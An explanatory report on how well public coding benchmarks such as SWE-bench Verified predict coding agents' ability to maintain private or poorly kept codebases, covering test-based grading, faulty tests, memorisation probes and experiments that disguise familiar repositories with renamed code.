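# Can language models keep private, messy codebases maintainable? What public benchmarks show and how to test it

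## What maintaining a codebase means, and what public coding benchmarks measure

Coding agents are language models that read files, run commands and edit software over many steps. Since 2023, researchers have measured their skill mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can grade. The best-known benchmarks draw on popular open-source projects. Anyone can download this code, so companies have very probably trained their language models on it. Most professional programmers work on private code that no outsider has read, and some of it has little documentation, few tests and a confusing structure. How well agents maintain such code over the years might differ from how well they score on public projects, for several reasons.

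### Repositories, tests and agents

A repository holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. Users and developers report faults or request features by writing issues, which are short texts in the project's tracker. To resolve an issue, a programmer edits a copy of the files and submits the edits as a pull request. The list of lines that a change adds and removes is called a patch. The project's maintainers, who have authority over the code, review the pull request and either merge it into the repository or reject it.

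Most established projects also contain tests, small programs that run a piece of the software and check the result. A test might submit a username with a space in it to a registration form and check that the form rejects it. A regression test is one that passed before a change and must still pass after it, to catch repairs that break something else. Tests cover only the behaviour that someone wrote them to check.

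A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, supplies tools, instructions and limits. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the research group's own test runs, describes a simple harness in which the model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the output, and takes the next action, until it finishes or uses up its allowance of text. A benchmark score reflects both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can change the score a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.

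### Maintainability and technical debt

Maintainability is how easily and safely people can understand, correct and extend code later. It is difficult to judge from a single change. Suppose two patches fix the same fault and pass the same tests, but one copies forty lines of existing logic into a second file. Users notice no difference, but the next programmer who changes that logic has to find both copies, and if they miss one, the fault returns. Programmers call the accumulated extra work from such shortcuts technical debt, by analogy with a loan, because a shortcut saves time today but makes later changes take more work until somebody cleans up the code.

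In this report, a low-quality, "messy" or "sloppy" repository has tangled or duplicated code, weak tests or little documentation. In tangled code, a change in one place can alter behaviour somewhere distant. Weak tests let that damage go unnoticed, and without documentation a newcomer has to guess the programmers' intentions from the code. Quality is separate from privacy, since a company can keep its private code in excellent order and plenty of public code is messy.

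Maintenance includes repairing faults, adding features, replacing outdated components, writing missing tests, and refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does.

### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds a benchmark from issues and pull requests. Each task comes from an issue that human developers have already resolved. The task django-11099 is a convenient example because it is so small. It concerns Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites in Python.

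Robert Grosse reported the issue on Django's tracker under the title *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. He explained that Django checks new usernames against a pattern meant to allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames with an invisible line break at the end. Grosse suggested ending the pattern with `\Z` instead, which matches only at the end of the text.

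The agent receives this issue text and the whole repository as it was before the repair. It does not receive the pull request, the developers' discussion or the new tests. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the later project history so that the agent can't look up the human solution. The agent has to find the right file, edit it and submit its patch.

A grading program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. A later version of Django's test file, Debian's *test_validators.py*, illustrates this kind of test by checking that Django rejects the username "trailingnewline" when a line break follows it. Regression tests check that the patch hasn't broken existing behavior. For example, the same file checks that Django refuses the password "godzilla" as too common, and a repair to usernames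 should not change that result. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

The change that Django's developers made, known as the reference patch or gold patch, alters two lines, according to the copy in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Grosse had also proposed a different symbol for the start of the pattern, but the project kept the existing one after a developer checked and concluded that it behaved identically there. An agent that followed Grosse's proposal exactly would produce a different patch with the same behaviour, and it should pass. The main attraction of grading by tests is that it allows for such differences.

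### The make-up of SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests and discarded every case that produced errors during installation or had no fail-to-pass test, meaning one that fails before the change and passes after it, which left 2,294 tasks. The projects are large, with an average of 438,000 lines of code outside the tests, but the average reference patch adds or removes only about 33 lines. The median task also has 51 other tests that check whether existing functions still work. The best model in the first experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

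Jimenez and colleagues wrote that they focused on popular repositories because these tend to be better maintained, with clear contributor guidelines and better test coverage. This is a sensible way to get tasks that a program can grade, but it excludes most of the repositories that would show how agents handle poorly maintained code.

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people judging each one. They removed 68.3%, mostly because the issue text was too vague or the tests could reject a correct solution. From the remainder OpenAI and the benchmark's creators assembled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that became the standard yardstick for coding agents. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, gives the number of tasks from each project:

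| Project | Purpose | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | websites | 850 | 231 |
| SymPy | symbolic mathematics | 386 | 75 |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 229 | 32 |
| Sphinx | documentation | 187 | 44 |
| Matplotlib | charts | 184 | 34 |
| pytest | software testing | 119 | 19 |
| xarray | scientific data | 110 | 22 |
| Astropy | astronomy | 95 | 22 |
| Pylint | code checking | 57 | 10 |
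| Requests | web requests | 44 | 8 |
| seaborn | statistical charts | 22 | 2 |
| Flask | websites | 11 | 1 |
| Total | | 2,294 | 500 |

Django makes up 37% of the original benchmark and 46% of the Verified set, so an agent's score depends heavily on its results on one project. Many of the changes are also small. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need only one or two changed lines.

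*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, June 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, is the fullest account of what the Verified set tests. It reports the screeners' estimates that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. These estimates may be too low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave engineers four of the tasks labelled as under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain also cite an analysis by Amazon that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

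Brand and Denain trace this narrowness to how the tasks were selected. Merged pull requests that also change the tests are often small, isolated repairs, and human reviewers then remove issues whose scope is unclear, including some that a person with more context could have solved. Some of the remaining issues, like Grosse's, suggest a solution, which Brand and Denain find acceptable because real bug reports often do the same. They think near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories without help. By February 2026 models had come fairly close, with the best one resolving 76.8% of the Verified tasks in a run that, as Willison notes, used the same instructions for every model.

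These scores barely measure maintainability. Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that passing tests is not enough, because model-written code was often less readable than human code. Many human patches also improved the structure of the surrounding code and prevented future problems, while the models fixed the immediate issue with little regard for the project's style. Those models are long out of date, but the grading still gives no credit for such improvements and can even penalise them. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests, because a model might otherwise reorganise the code reasonably, for example by renaming a function, and then fail when the original tests call the old name.

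### Why a public score may not carry over to private code

*Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data* (Ahmed, Bird and colleagues, 2024), an early direct study of the problem, tested whether models trained on public code worked equally well on Microsoft's proprietary code. The models completed code, summarised functions and wrote functions from summaries. For the programming language C#, results on public and private code were nearly the same. For C++, they were clearly worse on the private code. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to identifiers, the names that programmers give to functions and variables, although they call their search for causes inconclusive. The C# result suggests that private code is not always harder, though the study used short exercises and models that are now old, and it did not test agents.

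At least four differences could separate a score on SWE-bench from performance on a private repository.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce a fix from memory without working it out. For example, OpenAI got Gemini 3 Flash to recite the patch for django-11099, the task described above, from little more than the task's label. A direct test for contamination is to ask for the solution while withholding the code. Another is to compare a model's results on tasks from before and after the end of its training data. Jimenez and colleagues compared results by date in 2023 and saw little difference for most models, but resolve rates were below 5%, so memorization could have explained few successes.

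Familiarity is knowledge of a project's names, layout and conventions, without memory of the particular solution. Before opening a file, a model that has read years of Django code and discussion has a good idea of where Django checks usernames. Testing the model on new Django issues would remove contamination but not this advantage. It would have no such advantage on a private project. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026), a proposal for training models on unfamiliar code, notes that for private or newly released codebases the code itself is often the only available source of information, with no public examples of its use. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers can change the names in a known repository without changing its behaviour, or use unpublished code.

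Two repositories may differ in code quality even if both are unfamiliar to the model. A well-kept project has tests that an agent can run to check its work, and documentation that explains what the code is for. An experiment on code quality should give agents the same task in a clean and a messy version of one program. Comparing a tidy public project with an untidy private one would not separate the effect of quality from the effect of familiarity.

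The last difference is task length. SWE-bench gives the agent a fresh copy of a human-maintained repository for every task, so the agent never builds on its own earlier changes, and a duplicated function or careless shortcut doesn't make its later tasks harder. Maintaining a codebase for years takes hundreds of changes, each building on earlier ones, and technical debt becomes apparent only when somebody has to make the next change. Measuring it requires a sequence of tasks in which the agent keeps working on the code it has already changed.

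A trial on private code usually changes several of these conditions at once. For example, the private part of SWE-Bench Pro uses code from start-up companies and has larger tasks than SWE-bench Verified. A low score there is evidence of how well models do that kind of work, but it isn't enough by itself to show whether unfamiliar code, poor code or harder tasks caused the drop.

### Errors in the grading

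Faulty tests can also make scores too low. OpenAI describes a task from scikit-learn in which a user reported that a function ignored one of its options. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen while discussing the pull request. The agent could not see that discussion, so a correct fix would almost certainly fail the test.

Screening removed many, but not all, such cases from the Verified set. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of its tasks were still defective. OpenAI's 2026 audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, which were chosen because an OpenAI model often failed them. SWE-bench Pro has the same weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a hidden test that required two spaces where the task description called for one.

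Tests can also be too lenient, since a patch may pass all of them and still introduce a fault that none of them covers. Overly strict tests increase the effect of contamination, because a model that remembers the original patch can supply a detail that nobody could have inferred from the issue. The same defective task can therefore understate the ability of a model that hasn't seen the patch and overstate the ability of one that remembers it.

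## Probes of what models remember about public repositories

A memory probe is a question that a language model could hardly answer except from its training. For example, the tester shows the model an issue but no code, and asks which file needs changing. The answer for the Django username fault is `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. A model trained on Django's code may have memorized that path, but it might also guess it, since the issue mentions a `UsernameValidator` and many Python projects have a file called `validators.py`. Testers account for guessing by asking the same question about projects outside the benchmark and comparing the success rates. The comparison is more reliable when the two groups of tasks are similar, because the right file is easier to guess in some projects than in others.

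### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of one file to change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a file in the reference patch. On SWE-bench Verified, the models were right 60% to 76% of the time. On 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, no model exceeded 53%.

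Some issues name the file that needs fixing, for instance in a pasted error message. Liang and colleagues found such clues in 27.0% of the Verified issues and 25.7% of the outside ones, so the clues cannot explain much of the gap. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted only issues without any file path or import statement.

Two further groups of tasks help separate memory of particular tasks from familiarity with the projects. Accuracy was 57% to 71% on 200 other tasks from the original SWE-bench, and 50% to 68% on 217 newer issues from the same 12 projects. If the models had only memorised the Verified tasks, their accuracy on the newer issues should have dropped to the level for outside projects. It dropped only part of the way, which suggests that much of the advantage came from knowing the projects. Most of the newer issues appeared after the SWE-bench tasks were collected,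 but some may still predate the end of a model's training data, so the model may have seen them in training.

The reason the models did so much worse on the outside projects is less clear. The models have almost certainly read NumPy and pandas, which are as famous as anything in SWE-bench. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have overfitted to the 12 benchmark projects. Another possible reason is that the outside projects' layouts are harder to guess. Nearly half of the Verified tasks come from Django, whose folder names closely match its features, such as `forms` and `auth`. The study compares repository sizes for three of its task sets but not for the seven outside projects.

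Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs, which they drew from Ansible, Apache Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain and checked by hand for vagueness. They also used 109 issues from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025 in SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. They asked each question once with the issue alone and once with a list of the repository's files, and counted both how often the model named every file in the reference patch and how often it named at least one. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were as follows, and those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar:

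| Task set | Issue only, every file | Issue only, at least one | With file list, every file | With file list, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 72.8% | 76% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43% | 21% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the model did more than five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. But naming every file is much harder when a fix touches several, and the study doesn't report how many files the fixes touch. The sets seem to differ in this respect. With the file list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file for 87% of the January 2025 issues but every correct file for only 43%, while on Verified the two rates are close. If answers with at least one correct file count, the advantage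 on Verified falls to about two to one. When the model also has the file list, that advantage mostly disappears, and the model does slightly better on the January 2025 issues than on Verified. Prathifkumar and colleagues nevertheless describe the Verified results as "always significantly better".

The results with a file list are more relevant for judging agents, because an agent can list a repository's files with one command. Having memorized the layout saves it some searching, so a large gap without the file list doesn't imply an equally large gap in resolve rates.

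### Writing code back from memory

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce the code itself. From each file that the reference patch changes, they removed the functions it modifies, then gave the model the rest of the file, the issue and the missing functions' names. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's version that also appeared in the developers' repaired version (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or symbol). The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects.

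Here scores on the newer issues did fall almost to the outside level, so general familiarity with a project seems to have helped little. The models had apparently memorised specific older code. That code need not be the fix, since a patch often changes only a few lines of a long function, and a model that remembers the faulty version will also score well. Liang and colleagues checked this by comparing the output with both versions. On Verified, the Claude models' output was closer to the repaired version by a few percentage points, and the OpenAI models' output generally by less than two. On the newer issues, most models' output was closer to the faulty version. Memory of the fixes probably accounts for only a small part of the 34.9%.

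In a third test, the models saw only the lines just before a changed passage and had to continue the file. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, the highest share, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%, the lowest. This test had no comparison projects. A passage can be a single line, so some matches may be good guesses.

Some newer models still recall public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests agents on building 186 programs from written specifications, each based on a public repository, and measures overlap with the original code in sequences of 12 tokens. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 of the tasks, while eight other models never did. Those eight serve as a rough control because every model worked from the same specifications, and their results make it unlikely that the specifications alone caused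 the high overlap.

### Questioning a model until it recites the fix

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the task's label, description, reference patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw that information out of the other model. It could rewrite the model's instructions, try different questions, or supply the opening words of a reply for the model to continue. After each turn, a judging model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, from none to strong. When the rating was strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

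All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but apart from Gemini's reproduction of the username patch, the published examples are less complete than they first look. Given the label of a Django task and part of its title, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that the developers had added to stop a needless database query when a login has no username or password. But it put the condition before the line that looks for the username under another field name, such as an email address, while the developers had put it after. This would break logins on sites that use email addresses, so an agent that submitted the patch unchanged could fail.

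Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of an Astropy file and the comment above them word for word. The reference patch only deletes those lines, so any agent can read them in the old code during the task. The example is good evidence that the model had memorized the repository in detail, but weaker evidence that it had memorized the fix.

OpenAI does not report how many tasks produced strong recall. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human examiners judged that each model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of Verified tasks and recalled patch or test content on more than 18%.

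### When documentation supplies the answer

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, django-14725, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the guess that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI traces this to Django's release notes, which publicly summarize the changes in each version. The parameter's name supplied the missing detail, so the model did not have to remember the patch.

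Public discussion can help in the same way. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports that models answered questions about repositories with nearly word-for-word copies of accepted Stack Overflow answers. Their accuracy fell substantially when they were told to ignore what they already knew, although it is hard to tell how well a model can follow that instruction. A private project has no public discussion to draw on, and if it is also poorly documented, the agent can't make up for this by reading the repository.

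Details like `edit_only` matter so much because many of the tests are faulty. OpenAI examined 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found material flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demand a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one Pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions.
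- In 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One SymPy pull request repaired three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
- The remaining 5.1% have other problems.

These percentages amount to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies a model) gives a score of 93.9% on Verified, so the model failed only about 30 tasks per run. It must have passed at least 50 or so of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. The model may have remembered the solutions, but it could also have guessed some of the names from knowing a project's habits, and the reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks.

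OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure during training. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 because of broken tasks (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

### How many points depend on memory

Recall shows that a model has seen the material before, but not that it used this knowledge during a task or would have failed without it. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos Preview designed, built and tested its own solution, and only then seemed to recall the reference patch and copied its helper functions.

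Many researchers look for memorisation by measuring how closely an agent's patch resembles the developers' patch. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can mislead, because a model can infer a similar patch from the issue and the surrounding code, or remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. In *PatchBench* (2026), a study of security repairs, 8.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's patches closely resembled the developers' fix when it worked without access to the repository, compared with 22.0% when it worked as an agent that could read the repository. *PatchBench* treats the increase as a sign of memorisation. But reading the repository also gives an agent the names and coding style it needs to write a similar patch without remembering the developers' patch.

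*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) instead proposes running the same task in separate sessions to see whether the model keeps producing the same solution. This test has a similar weakness, because a model will also give the same answer every time when a bug has one obvious fix.

Anthropic used patch similarity to check the scores in its system card. A Claude model compared every patch with the reference and estimated the probability of memorisation, under instructions to discount overlap that any competent solver would produce. The suspicious tasks made up 8% to 15% of each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. Removing them reduced Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. On Verified, the original lead was 13 points. This is fairly good evidence that the newer model is better, especially as Anthropic also reports gains on internal tests that were not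 in any training data. It is weaker evidence about private code, because both models may have been trained on the same public projects.

Wu and colleagues estimate the effect of exposure without relying on patch similarity. They first test whether a model has read a repository by cutting off the code just before a word that is rare in other projects and hard to infer from the context, then checking whether the model supplies that word. Suppose a model correctly guesses 8% of such words in code it has never seen. Its chance of getting 20 or more out of 100 right in an unseen repository would be roughly one in ten thousand, so such a score would be strong evidence that the repository was in its training data. All the closed models they analysed appeared to have read all 12 SWE-bench projects.

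They then count a task as exposed if its fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. For the ten best submissions as of October 2025, this leaves 149 to 174 of the 500 Verified tasks unexposed. Resolve rates on those tasks were 5.2% to 11.8% lower in relative terms than on all 500, or about 4 to 8 percentage points. The best submission fell from 78.8% to 74.7%.

Wu and colleagues report relative drops of more than 20% on tasks that take an engineer one to four hours, and infer that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder. But there are few such tasks. One Claude 4 Sonnet submission went from solving 14 of 42 to solving 6 of 25, and two more successes would have nearly erased the difference. They also find that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for the best 2025 model. This is partly because newer models score higher, so the same drop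 in points is a smaller share of their score. In percentage points, the drop was 9.5 for GPT-4, 4.1 for the best 2025 model and 7.4 for GPT-5.

The estimate of 4 to 8 points could be too high or too low. A task counts as unexposed only if developers later removed or rewrote the repaired code, and code that needs rewriting may be harder to fix, which would exaggerate the effect of memory. A model may also have seen the fix for an unexposed task in an older copy of the project or read about it in a discussion, which would make the estimate too low. The more important limitation for private code is that the exposed and unexposed tasks all come from the same 12 projects, so the comparison measures the advantage of having seen the fix but not of being familiar with the project.

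Models can also fail tasks whose fixes were probably in their training data. Wu and colleagues identified 30 such tasks that all ten of the best submissions failed. In 16 of them, the agents edited the wrong place in the code.

### What an audit of public availability can show

Some audits search public code for copies of a benchmark's answers, without testing a model. *AgentSeal*, an open-source tool, has been used to do this for the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Licences are supposed to protect that benchmark, since many of its public projects have ones that make companies less likely to train on them deliberately. But other people copy public code into their own projects, courses and datasets, where a company might still collect it.

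The audit found the text of the reference patch in other repositories for 234 tasks, or 32%. For 148 tasks, the hidden test code was visible in the original pull request. Only 12 tasks matched the tool's own index of code likely to be in training data. The makers stress that the 32% is not a contamination rate, because they don't know when the copies appeared. Some copies may be in datasets that other researchers built from the same pull requests after the benchmark came out, too late to be in a given model's training data.

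An audit of this kind can identify tasks whose answers a model might have seen. Showing that a model did see them would require the dates of the copies and some knowledge of the developer's training data, and only tests of the model can show whether it remembers them. An audit that finds no copies doesn't rule out that a model saw the answers, because no public index matches a company's private training data. When OpenAI applied its questioning method to SWE-bench Pro, it found that recall was much rarer and milder than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete reference patch.

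## Experiments that disguise a familiar repository

A memory probe can show that a model knows Django well, but not how much that knowledge helps an agent repair it. To measure this, researchers give an agent the same bug twice, once in the original repository and once in a disguised copy. The copy behaves the same way and is run against the same tests, but researchers change its names, the order of its code or the wording of the issue. An agent that depends on recognising the project should do worse on the copy. The main difficulty is that a disguise can also make the code harder to read, and then even an agent that had never seen the project would do worse.

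### The four changes in SchrodingerRepo

The most thorough experiment of this kind is SchrodingerRepo, which Chen and colleagues describe in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They first tested whether models remembered the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Experts split each issue into pieces, ordered from general to specific, and showed the model the task's label and the first few pieces. They revealed more in each round and checked every reply for correct details they had not yet disclosed. Every model showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, but that figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which it could sometimes have guessed.

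They then disguised the tasks in four ways, separately and together. In the first, one language model reordered and paraphrased the issue, and a second checked that no requirement was missing.

The second change replaces names. A program collects the names of the project's own files, classes and functions, leaving out those from Python or outside libraries. It splits each name into words and gives each word a substitute to use throughout the repository. "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", so `QuerySet`, Django's class for a collection of database records, becomes `LedgerSuite`. The files on disk keep their real names. A translator between the agent and the repository puts the substitutes into everything the agent reads, including the issue, and converts the agent's commands back. The hidden tests still run because they call Django's functions by their original names.

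The third change shuffles the functions and classes within a file, and the methods within a class, as far as Python allows, since some definitions have to come after others that they use. In the fourth, a language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues made these two changes only in code that the reference patch touches, so the results may understate the effect of rearranging a whole repository.

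The comparison is fair only if the task stays the same. For each kind of change, reviewers compared 100 randomly chosen tasks with the originals and judged that they posed the same problem. Chen and colleagues also ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code. They kept a version only if the regression tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed, which showed that the bug was still there. This check misses changes in behaviour that no test covers. The translator doesn't change the program, but it might hinder the agent because it converts back only the substitutes that the agent has already seen. An agent that correctly guesses a substitute it hasn't seen might search for it and find nothing.

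### What the disguise costs

The table gives the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified. The disguised scores are averages over three runs, each with a different version of the disguise.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | Code reordered | Code rewritten | All four | Extra actions, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% | 62% |
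| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% | 81% |

With all four changes, resolve rates fall by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini had the largest drop, but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. On the full benchmark, the largest drop is 11.2 points.

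Renaming had the largest effect. Alone, it lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, which is all of DeepSeek's drop, most of GPT-5.1's and a little over half of GPT-5.4-mini's. Reordering and rewriting each lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Rewording the issue made no difference to two of the models and lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Three of these four models are small, cheap versions, and the fourth, GPT-5.1, performed poorly even without a disguise. The older GPT-5 scored 65.0% with the same harness in *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), so Chen and colleagues may have used settings that allowed GPT-5.1 little reasoning. Their results are weak evidence of how much the best agents of late 2026 depend on familiar names.

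The disguise affects effort more than success. Chen and colleagues sorted two models' actions by type and found that over 80% of the additional actions on the disguised code were exploration (moving around the repository, searching, reading, and running small pieces of code to see what they do). DeepSeek-v4-Flash explored the most, and its performance fell the least. A second experiment, with 144 questions about three other projects, had a similar result. GPT-5.4-mini took 18% more actions on the disguised code and lost 4.6 points out of 100, while DeepSeek took 43% more and lost half a point.

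### One bug with and without the disguise

The task django-11999 shows where the extra effort goes. For some database fields, Django automatically creates a method named `get_FOO_display`, where FOO is the field's name. A user complained that Django was overwriting their own version of this method.

In the original repository, the agent searches for the method's name in `django/db/models/` almost at once. The search returns two files. The agent sees in one of them that Django installs the method without checking whether it already exists, and adds the check. The run takes 37 actions.

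In the disguised repository, that folder is `storage_engine/object_models/` and the method is `render_FOO_label`. The agent lists the Python files, looks through the top-level folders, and searches the source code and tests for anything related to display. After finding the right code, it still reads the surrounding code, the tests and the configuration files, and sets up a small reproduction of the bug to make sure. It submits the same patch after 217 actions.

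Everything the agent needed was in the repository, so the fix was still possible, but the unfamiliar names made it take more actions. The example is extreme, since the disguise only roughly doubled the number of actions even for the most affected model. But Chen and colleagues stopped every run at 250 actions, so a slightly longer search would have counted as a failure. Some of the drop in resolve rates could come from agents that ran out of actions, and a higher limit might reduce that drop.

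### New tasks as a control

Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder by applying it to 110 SWE-rebench tasks that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, so the model could not have seen the solutions. It resolved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. If the new names or the translator were a serious obstacle in themselves, the score should have fallen here too.

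However, the sample is small. On Verified, the disguise reduced this model's successes by about 24%. The same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks out of 19, which random variation between runs could easily hide.

The action counts are better evidence because they come from all 110 tasks, including those the agent failed. They rose by 8% on the new tasks and by 76% on Verified. If the disguise slowed every reader equally, the gap would not be this large. Even before the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini averaged more actions on the new tasks (15.8) than on Verified (11.3), perhaps because it was already working without much prior knowledge or because the new tasks are harder.

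The control cannot separate the effect of remembering particular fixes from that of being familiar with a project, because the model may know neither the fixes nor some of the projects. But Chen and colleagues noticed that the disguise increased the number of actions more in old, widely used projects, which suggests that familiarity plays a part.

A comparison of older and newer Java bugs supports the same conclusion. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) replaced names with synonyms and made small structural changes, such as swapping one kind of loop for another. On Defects4J, a well-known older collection of bugs, all seven models did worse after the changes, by 4 to 16 points. On GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did slightly better. GPT-4o-mini fell by 8.7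 points, but on only 15 bugs. For four open models, the researchers could also measure how predictable the original code was to the model, which is a sign of familiarity, and the drops were largest for the most predictable code.

Part of the drop on Defects4J is probably an artefact of how the bugs were selected. De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code. Some of those fixes were lucky, and a second round of attempts would not fully repeat them even on unchanged code. The problem is worst for weak models such as StarCoder2, which succeeded in only 14% of its attempts on the selected bugs, and much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded in 77%.

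De Koning and colleagues also found that renaming alone rarely hurt performance, whereas in SchrodingerRepo it hurt more than any other change. One likely reason is that De Koning's team gave the model the faulty function, so it didn't have to search for it. Their new names were also synonyms, which kept the meaning of the originals.

### Unfamiliar names and bad names

`LedgerSuite` is an unfamiliar name for a collection of database records, but it could also mislead readers, because a ledger is a book of accounts. Even a programmer who had never heard of Django would probably find the disguised version harder to follow than the original. Some of the drop in SchrodingerRepo could therefore come from worse names rather than unfamiliar ones.

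The two explanations lead to different predictions for private code. The names in a private repository are unfamiliar to a model, but the repository's developers usually chose them to describe what the code does. If the loss of familiarity caused the drop, agents would lack the same advantage on any private project. If bad names caused it, agents could still do well on a private project with clear names, and they could do badly on a public one whose names are confusing.

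*ALIAS* (2026) has the most direct evidence that new names can lower a model's score even when memory isn't involved. It tests models on writing specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system should behave. When the task descriptions used substitute names, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 28.3% correct to 18.2%, which would normally suggest memorisation. But a Qwen model also lost 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen, and the amount of a published file that a model could continue from memory did not predict which tasks it would no longer solve. A drop therefore can't be attributed to memory without a comparison with unseen code. The 4.9 points can't simply be subtracted from SWE-bench results, because the models and the work are different.

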